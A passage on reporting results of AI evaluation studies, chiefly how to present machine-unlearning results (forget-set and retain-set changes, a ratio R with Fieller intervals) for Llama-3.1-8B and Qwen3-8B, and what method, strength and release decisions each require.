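The International Network recommends preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that undocumented departures from a preregistered plan undermine its purpose. A plan for reporting $R$ should state the minimum effect and how negative effects will be handled. The study should then report how many cases these rules excluded.

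### The unlearning result, rewritten

A study should report a ratio only alongside the two changes used to calculate it. The context-grounding audit, for example, reports that steering at a coefficient of 30 achieved 40% of the gain from a form of training, and it gives the three rates used to calculate that figure: 46.7% for the original model, 58.4% with steering and 75.9% with training.

The Llama-3.1-8B results can be presented the same way. The changes are in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals for $R$ use Fieller's method and treat the errors on the two sets as independent.

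| Method | Passes | Forget-set score (49.8 before) | Retain-set score (50.2 before) | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 5 | −2.0 (−3.4 to −0.5) | +0.3 (0.0 to 0.6) | −0.15 (−0.63 to 0.00) |
| GD | 5 | −6.3 (−7.8 to −4.7) | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| NPO | 10 | −22.9 (−25.2 to −20.6) | −15.8 (−16.3 to −15.2) | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.77) |

A short statement could accompany the table:

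NPO removed the most knowledge of the target authors, but it also removed a lot of knowledge about other authors. GD removed much less knowledge of the target authors and a little about the others. The KL method changed little. Each method ran at only one strength, and NPO trained for twice as long, so the results don't show which method does the least damage for the same amount of forgetting. The intervals may be too narrow because the forget set covers only ten authors.

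### What each decision needs

Choosing a method, choosing a strength and deciding whether to release a model require different parts of this information.

| What to report | Choosing a method | Choosing a strength | Deciding on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes, with the unmodified model's scores | Needed | Needed | Needed, along with the final scores |
| Strengths tried and the rule for choosing one | Needed | Needed | Only the strength to be released |
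| Paired intervals | Needed | Needed | Needed, plus intervals for the final scores |
| Control of equal strength | Needed | Useful | Not needed |
| Exclusion rules and the number of cases excluded | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| $R$, beside its two parts | Optional | Not needed | Not needed |

A control helps a developer choose a method by showing whether the method targets the right thing or just disturbs the model. $R$ is a poor guide for choosing a strength because it often favors the weakest run, so the developer needs to know the intended effect and the side effects at each strength, and to have a limit on acceptable damage.

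For a release decision, the size of the damage matters more than its cause, because users bear all of it. The developer needs final error rates, reported separately as in the main system cards, and a breakdown by user group. The tests should also cover the complete product. For example, of the three methods tested on Qwen3-8B, the KL method gave the lowest forget-set score (16.8) when the model ran alone, but the highest (36.9) when the model had a memory store and a search tool.

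Publishing the result for each question would let outsiders calculate paired intervals and check for uneven harm themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on model evaluations in January 2026, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures.
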